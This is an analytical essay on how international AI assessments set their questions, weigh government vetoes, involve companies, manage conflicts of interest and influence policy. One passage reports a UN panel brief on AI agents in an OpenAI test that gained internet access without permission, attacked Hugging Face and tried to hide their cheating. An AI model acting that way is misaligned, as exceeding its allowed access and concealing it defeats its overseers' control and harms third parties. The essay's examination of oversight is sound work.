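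The critics' own field also influences which omissions they notice. The Umeå researchers work on responsible AI and its governance, and they would have liked the panel to build on rules already in operation, such as the EU's AI Act and China's rules on algorithms. An economist or a child psychologist would have complained about a different omission. The researchers' request is reasonable, although the report they criticised already lists the effectiveness of governance instruments among the subjects planned for later briefs.

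Publishing the selection method, as Tucker and colleagues recommend, would address most of this. The panel could list the topics it considered, the criteria it used and its reasons for ranking some topics above others. Readers who disagreed with the ranking could then challenge specific criteria or reasons.

### What a veto does to a list of questions

The number of governments that must agree strongly affects which questions are kept. A simple calculation illustrates this, but it does not estimate how real governments behave.

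Suppose each government has a 1 percent chance of objecting to a particular question and decides independently of the others. If every government must endorse the question, a group of 30, roughly the number behind the Bletchley report, would accept it with probability 0.99³⁰, or about 74 percent. For the 193 members of the UN, the probability is 0.99¹⁹³, or about 14 percent. Out of 20 such questions, the smaller group would reject about five on average and the larger group about seventeen.

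Now suppose that a question stays if at least two-thirds of governments accept it. To remove it, 11 of the 30 governments would have to object, or 65 of the 193. If each government has a 1 percent chance of objecting, this almost never happens. The table shows the chance that a question stays, including when objections are more common.

| Chance that each government objects | All of 30 must agree | All of 193 must agree | Two-thirds of 30 must agree | Two-thirds of 193 must agree |
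|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 14% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 21% | Under 0.01% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 20% | 0.1% | Almost 0% | 97% | Almost 100% |
| 40% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 29% | 3% |

A two-thirds rule therefore protects a question that a fifth of governments dislike, but not one that two-fifths dislike. In the last row, the larger group is more likely to reject the question because, with more governments, the share of objectors is more likely to be close to 40 percent, which is above the one-third that the rule allows.

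Real objections are not independent, because governments negotiate in blocs. Tony Oweke, for example, spoke for 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations. If those countries always acted as one, a UN decision would involve 60 separate actors, and a question's chance of surviving a unanimous vote would rise from 14 to about 55 percent. Under the two-thirds rule, the risk of removal would instead rise from almost nothing to about 1 percent, because the bloc has far more than the 65 votes needed to remove a question. In practice, the bloc's members do not always agree. India and Uruguay, for instance, disagreed about recommendations at the June hearing.

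The assumption that every question faces the same risk is even less realistic. Hardly any government would object to a question about AI in crop forecasting, while several would almost certainly object to one about the use of AI by intelligence services. Under a unanimity rule, one government could remove the second question even if the other 192 accepted it. The rule would then remove the questions on which governments most need independent evidence and leave the safe ones. Objections can also spread, because a government that has lost a question it wanted has a reason to oppose another government's.

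### Other ways to divide the choice

The experts' control over the questions depends heavily on whether votes are needed to approve their list or to change it. In the council of 40 member states that Morse and colleagues proposed, the experts' text would stand unless a two-thirds majority, or 27 states, voted to change it, although any single state could add a dissenting footnote. They designed this rule for the wording of the report, but it could also apply to a list of questions. Each question on the experts' list would stay unless 27 states voted to delete it.

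If the rule instead required two-thirds of the council to approve each question, 14 states could remove one. The two rules sound similar, but this one would give a minority much more power. The plan by Morse and colleagues contains both kinds of rule, since two-thirds of the council would also have to approve the finished report. Fourteen states could therefore block the whole report even though they could not change a sentence in it.

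Governments could also be allowed to add questions but not delete them. This would meet most of the case for involving them, because a country could add concerns the experts had overlooked. Additions would make the report longer, so the experts would need some way to refuse or combine requests, or to answer briefly that no good evidence exists. Morse and colleagues suggested a version of this for special reports on timely topics, which the council of states could request, with the final decision left to the head of the relevant expert group. An unfriendly government could still try to crowd out other subjects by filling the list with harmless ones, so a limit of one or two additions per country or region might be necessary.

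A requirement to publish reasons would make it harder to reject questions. A government that wanted to drop a question would have to publish its name and argument alongside it, and so would experts who declined a government's request. Readers normally have no earlier version to show them what was left out, and the list of rejected questions would give them one. Governments could still offer polite excuses, and some would cite security and say nothing more. But a journalist or a rival government could ask why a country considered a question about its own leading industry premature.

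A time limit would keep slow governments from holding up the choice of questions. The experts could circulate their list of questions and treat silence after, say, thirty days as acceptance, which diplomats call a silence procedure. A hostile government could still object on the last day, so there must also be a rule for settling objections, either by a vote or by a decision of the experts.

Some questions could stay the same from one edition to the next. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which reports every five years, gives its panel of experts 12 standing questions and asks them to compare their answers with those of the previous panel (Smith, 2026, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*). Readers would notice if a later panel dropped one. The Global Observatory similarly thinks the UN panel needs a method it can repeat each year, so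 that governments can see whether their policies are reducing risks. But old questions take up space as the technology changes, so standing questions work best when they are broad and few.

Even a good list will be out of date before the report appears, so the authors need a right to add urgent topics. The UN panel has this right through its thematic briefs. The first brief was published on 21 September 2026, according to ABC Color's *El jaqueo de OpenAI a Hugging Face refleja pérdida de control* (2026). It was about an incident in which AI agents escaped their limits during a test by OpenAI and attacked the company Hugging Face, a subject the panel had not listed in July.

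The brief described how around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, gained internet access without permission and tried to hide their cheating, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The panel concluded that the incident gives no assurance that people can reliably control such agents as they become more capable. It published the brief about two months after the attack ended. If every government had had to endorse the subject first, any one of them could have blocked the brief or delayed it until the annual report.

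The right to add topics also has risks. Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. Loss of control over AI is also one of Bengio's long-standing concerns, and a sceptic could see the choice of subject as another example of the emphasis that Tucker and colleagues criticised. This subject is easy to defend because the incident was real, recent and serious. Publishing a short explanation of why each brief could not wait would help with less obvious choices.

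### One question under three scopes

AI-enabled cyberattacks are a good test of these arrangements because they involve criminals, companies, armed forces and intelligence services. A government might ask how AI is changing the danger of cyberattacks on its hospitals, banks and power grid, and how it could respond.

Under a civilian-only scope like the UN panel's, experts can describe the technology in detail. The panel's July report explains that an advanced model found a flaw that had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On a test in which AI agents must reproduce known software flaws, the best success rate rose from 22.6 to 83.1 percent in about a year. The panel also explains that defenders can use the same abilities to fix flaws before attackers find them.

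The panel says less about who the attackers are. In its executive summary, it mentions criminals, "bad actors" and novice private actors, but not states. A hospital administrator needs to know about all of them, since a military unit may be far more skilled and patient than a criminal gang. The panel's scope is also unclear because states and regions interpret the "military domain" differently, according to UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute. Hackers who work for a civilian intelligence agency might fall within that scope in one country's view and outside it in another's.

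The UN discusses military AI separately. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that the General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on it in 2026, but describes many of the talks on AI, peace and security as still exploratory. Informal exchanges among diplomats can't replace an assessment, so the military questions that the panel leaves out may go unanswered.

A frontier-risk scope produces different gaps because it directs experts to what the newest systems add to an attacker's abilities. According to The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that attackers increasingly use AI to discover weaknesses and write malicious code, but that there is not yet enough data to tell whether attackers or defenders have gained more. The report also discusses how hard it is to restrict harmful uses without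 slowing defenders. A government deciding how to regulate the most advanced models would find this useful.

But many countries are vulnerable for reasons that have little to do with new AI capabilities. The UN panel points to poorer countries' reliance on foreign software and their limited capacity to recover from attacks. It also says that developers have restricted some of the strongest models to selected organisations, which leaves others without the best tools for finding flaws in their own systems. A report focused on new capabilities could give these problems little attention, although they may matter more to a small country than the latest model does.

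In the third case, experts draw up a broad list that does not exclude military questions, and governments may delete items. The table divides the question into parts. No AI assessment has tried this, so the last column is a judgement about governments' motives.

| Part of the question | Civilian-only scope | Frontier-risk scope | Scope with government deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can AI systems do to find and exploit flaws? | Covered | Covered for the newest systems | Probably survives |
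| How do criminals use them? | Covered | Covered | Survives |
| How do armed forces and intelligence services use them? | Military use excluded, intelligence services unclear | Covered where it shows what new systems add | Probably deleted |
| Which countries are least able to defend themselves? | Covered | Likely to get little space | At risk from countries that fear exposure |
| Do companies' safeguards and limits on access work? | Covered | Covered | At risk from countries with leading AI companies |

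A state that carries out cyber operations would want to remove the third item, and rivals with their own operations to protect would probably support it. One government might have the fourth removed to keep its weaknesses out of an international report, and another might have the fifth removed to protect an important industry. The finished report would accurately describe what AI can do and how criminals use it, but a minister who read it would reasonably conclude that cyberattacks are a matter for the police and would spend the budget accordingly. Agreements between states not to attack hospitals and power grids might never come up.

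If deleting a question required a two-thirds majority, the question on company safeguards would probably survive, since few countries have leading AI companies to protect. The question on armed forces might not, because many governments have a reason to oppose it. If governments had to give public reasons for deletions, the minister would at least learn that the question had existed and which governments had wanted it removed.

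## How can companies contribute without shaping the findings?

Companies can give an AI assessment evidence and corrections without controlling it, as long as people with no stake in the companies decide what the evidence shows. This is hard to arrange because developers hold much of the best evidence about their own systems. Company staff already contribute to both AI assessments, but neither project has published enough for outsiders to tell what difference those contributions made.

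In 2025, private companies produced 91 percent of notable AI models, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. They also choose most of the safety results that governments see. Many of the specialists who understand these models best work for the developers or depend on them for research funding. An assessment that excluded all these specialists would contain little about the newest systems, but including them without limits would let the industry help judge its own products.

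### Five roles

Companies can take part in an assessment in five ways, and a safeguard that works for one may do nothing for another.

| Role | What the company contributes | How it can bias the report | Safeguard that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier of data | Test results, usage figures and incident records that nobody else has | It releases mainly the results that suit it | The same data request to every developer, with outside checks |
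| Reviewer | Corrections from people who know the systems | It corrects only the errors that hurt it | Published comments and replies |
| Author or panel member | Practical knowledge of how companies build and test AI | Its employee favours it, perhaps without noticing | Public declarations of interest, and no part in conclusions that affect the employer |
| Donor | Money for staff, travel and meetings | Authors avoid offending a funder they will need again | A pooled fund, with amounts and conditions published |
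| Agenda-setter | Knowledge of what is coming next | It draws attention to the questions it wants answered | Public suggestions that the experts can refuse |

One company can hold several roles. Google DeepMind reviewed the 2026 International AI Safety Report and employs a member of the UN panel. It also developed AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and is the panel's first example of a useful scientific application.

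### Evidence that only developers have

The 2024 interim report used only published sources and had no way to accept confidential company data, as Pouget and colleagues pointed out. The only company evidence available to the writers was therefore what companies chose to publish. This kept companies out of the drafting but gave them considerable control over what the writers could read.

Some findings in the 2026 edition still rely on companies' own accounts. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies for the finding that state-associated groups use AI in cyber operations. They also report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Outsiders can't repeat a company's monitoring of its own users, and they rarely see the full results of pre-release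 tests. By naming the companies as the source, Bengio and colleagues at least let readers know whose claims they are relying on.

The UN panel treats this dependence as a weakness in how the world checks AI, saying that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". It warns that developers design most of the methods for testing the safety of their own systems, and that government experts mostly receive the test data developers choose to share.

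Tucker and colleagues object that the panel then relies heavily on the same kind of evidence, such as benchmark scores and estimates of how quickly AI agents are becoming able to complete longer tasks. They want the panel to state how it corrects for the source of this evidence, but they don't ask it to discard the evidence.

The objection is fair, although the evidence they call "developer-adjacent" varies in how close it is to developers. The best-known estimates of task length come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, METR says it refuses funding from AI companies, though the companies give it substantial free use of their models for testing. (Protos did not verify the headline's wider allegation.) METR is freer than a developer's own staff to publish an unwelcome result, but a developer could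 withdraw the access its work depends on.

A more specific complaint concerns Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. According to flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on a personal blog, the panel's claims about Mythos rest on two Anthropic web pages and a post by Mozilla, which took part in Anthropic's Glasswing project. Both Anthropic and Mozilla would have an interest in the project looking successful.

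Interested parties can still be right, and outsiders can check some of their claims. For example, an AI model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. The code is public, so any competent programmer can confirm that the flaw existed. But outsiders can't confirm how many attempts the model needed, how much its developers helped, or how many false alarms it raised. A government would need those details to judge how dangerous the model is.

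A company gains from making its models look powerful when it is raising money and from making them look safe when it is facing regulation. It may be doing both in the same month, so the direction of the bias isn't obvious, and readers can't correct for it by discounting everything the company publishes.

### Company reviewers

The 2026 International AI Safety Report lists 18 industry reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as smaller or less prominent firms such as Cohere, Naver and Digital Umuganda. No Chinese developer is on the list, so they apparently lacked the chance American developers had to correct mistakes about their models before publication.

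Industry can also comment through routes other than the 18 organisations. The edition thanks about 70 informal reviewers by name, without giving their affiliations. One of them is James Manyika, a senior Google executive. Governments can also bring in company staff, as Japan did when it nominated a Sony executive to the Expert Advisory Panel.

None of the 33 listed writers gives a leading AI developer as an affiliation. Most work at universities, research institutes or nonprofits. This separates commenting from writing, though an affiliation doesn't show a writer's past jobs, shareholdings or research grants.

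Bengio and colleagues write that the team considers reviewers' feedback and incorporates it "where appropriate". They don't say how many company comments they accepted, or on which subjects. No company could have forced a change, because the chair has the final say over content, but a company could still have biased the text by persuading the team.

A company has more reason to correct errors that make its model look too dangerous than errors that make it look too safe. Even if every correction it sends is accurate, the finished chapter would still favour the company. Civil society reviewers would struggle to fix this bias because they don't know what the company left out.

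Publishing the comments and replies, as the IPCC does, would reveal part of this pattern. The writers could also ask each developer whether the draft understates any risk from its systems, and publish the answer. If it later emerged that a company had answered "no" while knowing of such a risk, it could be asked to explain its answer.

### Company employees on the UN panel

Four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main posts at US technology firms, as the Council on Foreign Relations points out. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page shows who they are:

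- Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya.
- Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind.
- Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta.
- Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce and also a professor at Stanford.

Several other members have ties to companies. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, Russia's state-controlled bank, and Román Orús co-founded the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing. Jian Wang, now at a Chinese research laboratory, founded Alibaba Cloud. Nobody on the panel works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

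The limit of two members per affiliation prevents any one company from filling the panel, but it doesn't cap the number of members from the industry as a whole. Competing companies may still agree on how much regulation they want.

The argument for including company employees is that they know how companies decide to release a model and where safety testing gets cut short, which academics often have to guess. But they usually can't disclose their employers' confidential data, so the panel still has to obtain that data some other way.

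The risk is also easy to exaggerate. No member can block publication, and the four could stop a finding only if it needed more than 36 of the 40 members to agree. Their jobs also differ. Tadesse's lab at Microsoft, for example, works with governments and nonprofits, which is very different from working in the company's sales department.

Companies could more plausibly influence particular passages than the whole report. The panel compares proprietary models, which developers keep closed, with open-weight models. This comparison affects what governments might restrict, and Meta, Google and Microsoft have money at stake. Members could join any working group's discussions, and the panel hasn't published a rule excluding employees from discussions about their employer. The Council on Foreign Relations says some of the four companies have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their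 staff, so an employee might hesitate to support a critical sentence even without being told to.

### Disclosure and recusal

The UN General Assembly resolution that created the panel requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality, and members to keep their disclosures up to date. When governments made disclosure compulsory, they also dropped a broader definition of conflicts as "actual, potential and perceived" that was in an earlier draft (United Nations, 2025).

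The resolution doesn't specify who examines the disclosures, whether the public may see them, or what happens when one reveals a conflict. It also has no rule requiring members to step aside from matters that affect their interests. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the members that their independence from governments and companies was "grounded in conflict-of-interest safeguards", according to the United Nations, but readers can't yet see how those safeguards work.

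Other scientific bodies offer several models. Tucker and colleagues describe a range of practices:

- The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates drugs for the EU, puts individual experts' declarations in a searchable public database.
- The World Health Organization (WHO) discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports.
- The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, and a standing committee reviews them.

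The Guardian recently examined the 223 lead authors working on the IPCC's next report on cutting emissions and found 20 cases that raised strong concerns about conflicts of interest, according to National Herald's *IPCC authors linked to Saudi Aramco, fossil fuel interests*. Eleven involved authors linked to Saudi Arabia. One coordinating lead author, Mustafa Babiker, has worked for the oil company Saudi Aramco for 20 years. Another Aramco employee is a lead author on energy systems, but the IPCC lists him under Imperial College London, where he holds an honorary post.

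In March 2026, the IPCC's committee had reported no conflicts of interest among the authors selected for the new assessment. Because the declarations are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether the authors left something out or the committee knew of these jobs and considered them acceptable. The investigation doesn't show that anyone slanted a chapter, and an oil company's engineers may know more than most academics about storing carbon underground. Still, a reader who saw only "Imperial College London" would have had no reason to look more closely at the passages the author from Aramco worked on. The UN panel does better because its website names its members' employers.

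Public disclosure alone wouldn't settle what a member with a conflict of interest may do. The WHO's cancer agency, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), has a useful rule for this. When it evaluates whether a substance causes cancer, it can invite an expert with a conflict as an "invited specialist", who shares knowledge with the group but doesn't draft the text on cancer data or take part in the final evaluation.

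The IARC model suits AI better than ordinary recusal. An expert who works for a drug company can step aside when a committee discusses that company's drug and still contribute to everything else. But Google sells AI for offices, hospitals, schools and programmers, so a Google employee who stepped aside whenever Google had an interest would miss most of an AI report. As invited specialists, company employees could answer questions on any chapter but would leave the conclusions to others.

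Demoting four of the panel's current members to specialists before their terms end would be awkward. The panel could instead publish all 40 declarations, set up the conflict-of-interest committee that Tucker and colleagues recommend, and let it decide who must leave the room for specific findings. At the next appointments, governments could decide whether company employees should be members at all. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, gives a reason to take such steps even when everyone trusts the experts. Its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that allegations of conflict can undermine a report however competent its authors are.

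### Donors

The panel's first report lists four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of the philanthropic network of eBay's founder. The secretariat writes that the panel could not have done its work without them. No AI developer is on the list, but one could donate, because the General Assembly encouraged the private sector to contribute and required only that donations be public.

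The panel hasn't disclosed how much each donor gave, how much of the support was in kind, or whether conditions applied. Tucker and colleagues stress that this isn't evidence of undue influence. But the amounts matter, because a donor who covers 60 percent of the costs can end the work by withdrawing, whereas losing one who covers 5 percent would have little effect.

They also find it awkward that a panel concerned about the concentration of AI power depends on money from three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth. Such money is difficult to avoid in this field. Tech Policy Press, which published their criticism, has itself received grants from the Omidyar Network, as it disclosed below the article.

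The panel's financial ties may extend beyond its own donors. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such a tie is usually weaker than a salaried one, and a conflict of interest doesn't show that anyone changed a finding. But if the panel had published itemised declarations of interest at the start, readers could have weighed the ties themselves before a newspaper reported them.

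Tucker and colleagues recommend a pooled or ring-fenced fund in place of donations that countries earmark for particular purposes. With pooled money, a donor can't pay for a chapter on its favourite subject or withdraw support from one it dislikes, but it can still refuse to contribute the following year. Multi-year commitments would reduce the pressure this puts on the panel. Excluding companies whose products the panel assesses would make little difference to its funding, since it managed its first report without them.

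### Companies and the agenda

Companies influence an assessment's questions even when they have no part in it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, industry pays for much AI research, which encourages work on commercial applications over work on the effects on society. An assessment will therefore have many studies to draw on about how well AI writes software, and fewer about what happens to the programmers it replaces.

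Executives also have more visible roles in the UN's work on AI. In the week that the UN panel released its report, news emerged that the UN and its telecommunications agency were convening an AI for Good Global Commission. Common Dreams reported that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, would co-chair it with Rwanda's president, and that its members would include the head of Amazon and a co-founder of Anthropic. The commission is separate from the scientific panel, but the commission's priorities could reach the panel's scientists informally, because the telecommunications agency supplied two of the panel's rapporteurs and Salesforce's chief scientist is a panel member.

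Companies can make useful suggestions because a developer knows months before anyone else that its next model will be able to do something new. A panel that learned this early could plan a thematic brief. Companies should make such suggestions publicly and in writing, like everyone else. The experts can also offset the bias in existing research by listing important questions that nobody has studied, which gives public funders a reason to pay for studying them.

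### Trusted intermediaries

Pouget and colleagues proposed a way to get more company data without involving companies in the drafting. A trusted intermediary would receive confidential information from developers and filter, aggregate and anonymise it before publication. The data could include test results, usage figures and observed effects of AI systems. One participant in their workshop reported that companies were interested in such arrangements.

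They left the details open, but the process could be simple. The authors would tell the intermediary what they need to know, and the intermediary would send the same request to every major developer. It would then check the replies, ask about gaps, and publish a combined result that the authors could cite like any other source. Identical requests would make it harder for companies to send only their best numbers.

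Combining the data creates a problem when there are few companies. Suppose five developers report how often their models help with a dangerous request during testing, and the rates are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 percent. The average is 4 percent, which is not close to any developer's rate and hides the one that should worry a government. With only two developers, each could work out the other's figure from the average and its own. The intermediary could publish the range as well as the average, and warn the relevant regulators privately about the outlier. But a hospital choosing a model would learn very little from either figure, because aggregated data works much better for tracking trends across an industry than for judging a product.

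It is also unclear who should do the job. Pouget and colleagues thought that national AI safety institutes were well placed, but noted that institutes with regulatory powers may have a different relationship with companies. A regulator can demand data, but a company will be careful about what it volunteers to a body that can fine it. An institute without such powers may be told more in confidence, but it can't compel a company to keep sharing information.

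Government institutes also answer to their governments, so one might be reluctant to release an embarrassing result about a leading national company, or might withhold a cyber finding for security reasons. The UK's institute already supplies most of the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report. If it also filtered the company data, it would influence both what evidence the writers received and how reviewers' comments reached the chair. Having two or more institutes in different countries check each other's summaries would be safer than relying on one.

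Besides collecting documents, an intermediary could run its own tests on closed models and publish the results. For example, the UN panel describes a method for detecting dishonest behaviour by analysing a model's internal activity. Outsiders can assess this method on closed models only if developers give trusted evaluators deeper access. If an intermediary had that access, the assessment could use its results without breaking the rule against doing new studies, and readers would no longer depend on the developer's account.

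### Checking findings without seeing the data

For each finding based on confidential evidence, the report could state how many companies the intermediary asked, how many answered, who ran the tests and when. Readers could then examine how the evidence reached the report without seeing the evidence itself. If three of eight developers replied, for example, readers would know that the evidence was partial.

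Two or three authors without industry ties could also read the underlying data under a confidentiality agreement and confirm that the published summary matches it. The IPCC's rule on unpublished material lets every reviewer make this check, but here a few authors would make it on everyone's behalf. Their confirmation would carry more weight if they could publicly refuse to give it.

An intermediary could provide a stronger check by promising to publish the detailed data after two years, except for anything that would help an attacker. By then most test results would have lost their commercial value, since companies replace their models within a year or so. Researchers could then check whether the earlier summaries had been honest. This would come too late to correct the original report, but expecting the check would give the intermediary a reason to be careful.

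Until such arrangements exist, the authors should express less confidence in findings that nobody outside a company has verified. They should also avoid basing a headline conclusion on such a finding alone.

### Making disclosure less voluntary

These arrangements work better if companies have to share the data. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of advanced AI in 2025, but describe most risk-management initiatives as voluntary. A company can weaken a voluntary framework or stop reporting when the results become embarrassing, and an assessment would then lose evidence when it was most needed.

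A few governments have begun to require companies to disclose information. The UN panel notes that providers of high-risk AI systems in the European Union will have to report serious incidents. In September 2025, California passed a law that requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to a state office, and the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks. The office is due to start publishing anonymised annual summaries in 2027, which would make it roughly the kind of intermediary Pouget and colleagues had in mind.

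Incident reports cover only part of what an assessment needs. They record harm or near misses after the fact, but authors writing about dangerous capabilities also want the results of tests that companies ran before release, including those that went badly. Companies can also take a narrow view of which incidents are "serious." A law in one jurisdiction gives the data to that government, and an international panel may never see it unless the law allows officials to share it.

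Pouget and colleagues mention safe harbour rules, which protect companies from some legal consequences when they share information, as a further incentive. These rules would encourage companies to be open about failed tests, but they could also shelter a company that had behaved recklessly. A reasonable compromise would protect companies when they report but leave them liable for the harm. Governments could then require developers to answer the intermediary's standard request, so the assessment's writers would not have to negotiate for access each year with the companies they are assessing.

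## Do governments listen to reports they did not shape?

Supporters of a larger government role in scientific assessments argue that governments act on findings they helped to produce and ignore the rest. Research on environmental assessments supports the first claim more than the second. Taking part seems to make governments and other users more receptive, but there is little evidence that they need a veto over the text or the questions. It is too early to credit either AI assessment with changing a major decision. The United States declined to support the 2026 International AI Safety Report, but it had also skipped an IPCC meeting where it could have blocked any decision.

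### What the environmental cases found

*Global Environmental Assessments* (Mitchell, Clark and colleagues, 2006) collects nine case studies from the research programme that developed the framework of credibility, salience and legitimacy. They range from UN negotiations on genetically modified organisms to farmers in Zimbabwe deciding what to plant after a rainfall forecast.

In the opening chapter of *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006) write that they had expected a report's content, and its authors' links with its users, to explain most of the difference in influence between reports. After a first round of cases, they decided that the report was almost always the wrong thing to study, and that influence depended on the process around it, in which scientists, officials and others collected data, argued and learned from one another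 before and after publication.

Two of their main conclusions are that influential assessments involve users in producing the knowledge, and that many users need help before they can contribute or understand the results. A ministry with no AI specialists, for example, gains little from the right to comment on a long technical draft.

Officials can participate in this sense without approving a text. The water managers in Nebraska chose the questions for a model of their aquifer and left the modelling to federal scientists. An official who helps plan an AI assessment or comments on its drafts participates in much the same way. The book therefore supports consulting governments at least as well as it supports giving them a veto.

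Some assessments gained influence without much participation. Noelle Eckley Selin's chapter covers assessments under an air pollution treaty for Europe and North America. These assessments had a significant influence on worldwide negotiations over persistent organic pollutants (toxic chemicals that last for years in the environment), although many of the negotiating countries had no part in them. Wendy Torrance examines why a 1985 assessment from Villach, Austria, transformed the climate debate when earlier ones had not. The scientists at Villach attended in a personal capacity, and no government approved their conclusions. Torrance attributes much of the assessment's influence to the political context, and Stacy VanDeveer attributes the influence that acid rain assessments gained in Central and Eastern Europe mainly to political change.

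Clark and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is limited because they set out to explore propositions for later researchers to test, not to test hypotheses themselves. They also widened their definition of influence. At first, they counted an assessment as influential if it led governments or others to adopt different policies or behaviour. Later, they also counted changes in beliefs, goals, institutions and the public agenda. The wider definition includes slow effects, such as those of sea-level projections in Maine and Hawaii, which did little to change coastal management directly but contributed to longer-term shifts. It also makes it harder to find an assessment that had no influence.

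Taking part in an assessment and acting on its results may also have the same cause. A government that already worries about a problem sends its experts to the assessment and later passes a law, which it might have passed anyway. Nine case studies can't distinguish this explanation from the one advocates of steering prefer, which is that taking part makes governments more likely to act.

AI may also be a harder case than most environmental problems. Clark and colleagues describe a sceptical school in international relations that expects science to have little independent effect where security and economic priorities are at stake, because governments suspect one another of using information to gain an advantage. On this view, an American or Chinese official will ask who benefits from a finding on AI before asking whether it is true. Taking part in an assessment can reduce governments' suspicion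 of it, which is probably the best argument for involving them.

### The Stern Review

Pouget and colleagues cite the Stern Review as a report that influenced the UN without any formal link to it. The UK government commissioned this study of the economics of climate change from the economist Nicholas Stern, who published it in 2006. Its memorable message was that unchecked climate change would cost the equivalent of at least 5 percent of global GDP every year, while avoiding the worst effects would cost about 1 percent. No group of governments had to approve those numbers. Pouget and colleagues say the UN's use of the review made both the review and the UN's own reports more credible.

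Economists including William Nordhaus objected that the 5 percent figure depended on giving unusual weight to losses in the distant future. Governments negotiating a summary line by line would probably have dropped a number so open to dispute, though it was the part of the review that people remembered.

The Stern Review shows that a report can reach governments that did not help write it. The evidence that they acted on it is weaker, since Pouget and colleagues give the review one paragraph and name no decision that it changed. Unlike writers on AI, Stern could also build on science that governments had already accepted, because the IPCC had published three assessments by 2001.

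The Stern Review was also steered to some degree, because one government chose its question and paid for the work. The International AI Safety Report began in much the same way. If AI assessments followed the Stern Review's model, the sponsor would set the question and then leave the text alone.

### Traces in AI policy

The argument for steering is about whether an assessment changes what governments decide. Ministers may praise an assessment, officials may cite it, and legislators may borrow its categories, but none of this shows that it changed a government's decision.

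Summits are an obvious place to look for such effects, because each edition of the International AI Safety Report comes out shortly before one. In February 2026, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) said that the findings would inform discussions at the summit in India, and the British AI minister wrote in his foreword that the summit would showcase the report. Both statements predate the summit, so they can't show what governments did there.

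Declarations are not a much better guide. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United Kingdom and the United States refused to sign the closing declaration, although the UK had commissioned the report. The decision to sign depends on everything else in the text, so a refusal is weak evidence of what a government thinks of the science.

Leaders' priorities have also moved independently of the evidence. According to Lawfare, the G7 was at first enthusiastic about AI, then grew more concerned about safety, and then shifted back towards prosperity. Bengio and colleagues, meanwhile, found growing real-world evidence for several of the risks.

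The Global Dialogue in Geneva is a better test, because governments created it partly to hear from the UN Scientific Panel. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Recurring themes in the co-chairs' summary included unequal access to AI among countries, capacity and infrastructure, human rights, and child protection.

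The panel's report covers these subjects, but governments had stated their priorities before they could read it. Consultations for the Dialogue began in January 2026 and drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). A summary that stresses capacity-building could just reflect what governments already wanted.

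*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging view from a closed discussion on 23 July. Some participants thought the panel had extended the UN's account of AI beyond capacity-building into safety and security. They also thought views of the risks were converging across international forums, partly because of the two assessments. Others found the Geneva talks abstract. The published summary doesn't name the speakers, so readers can't tell whether any of them had worked on either assessment.

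The panel's findings do not automatically set the Dialogue's agenda. In November, the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggested that the new co-chairs could use the panel's work as a "trusted scientific compass" for planning the second session, in New York in May 2027. That session is the last that governments have mandated so far, according to Tanner and colleagues. The panel's members serve until 2029, so they could still have reports to write after the Dialogue, their main audience, has ended.

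The most concrete signs that governments use the International AI Safety Report are in laws. Tanner and colleagues write that the reporting rules in SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, draw on the report as well as on the state's own study. Participants in the July discussion also said that the report's three risk categories (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law and guide later work on tracking risks.

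China nominated an adviser to the report, so its use of the categories is consistent with the idea that governments act on reports they helped produce. California's legislators also used the report, although the state had no seat of its own on the Expert Advisory Panel.

Neither case shows that the report changed a government's decision. California's legislature had passed a stricter bill in August 2024, before the report's first full edition came out, and the governor vetoed it. The report may have helped legislators decide which incidents companies must disclose, but they already wanted a law. Borrowing the report's categories does have practical effects, since an official whose form has a category for malfunctions will collect reports of them, but it doesn't show that a government restricted anything it would otherwise have allowed.

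An assessment may influence governments without being cited. Tino Cuéllar, who co-led California's study, was also an informal reviewer of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Clark and colleagues thought such contacts mattered more than the printed report.

### Why the United States is missing from the 2026 report

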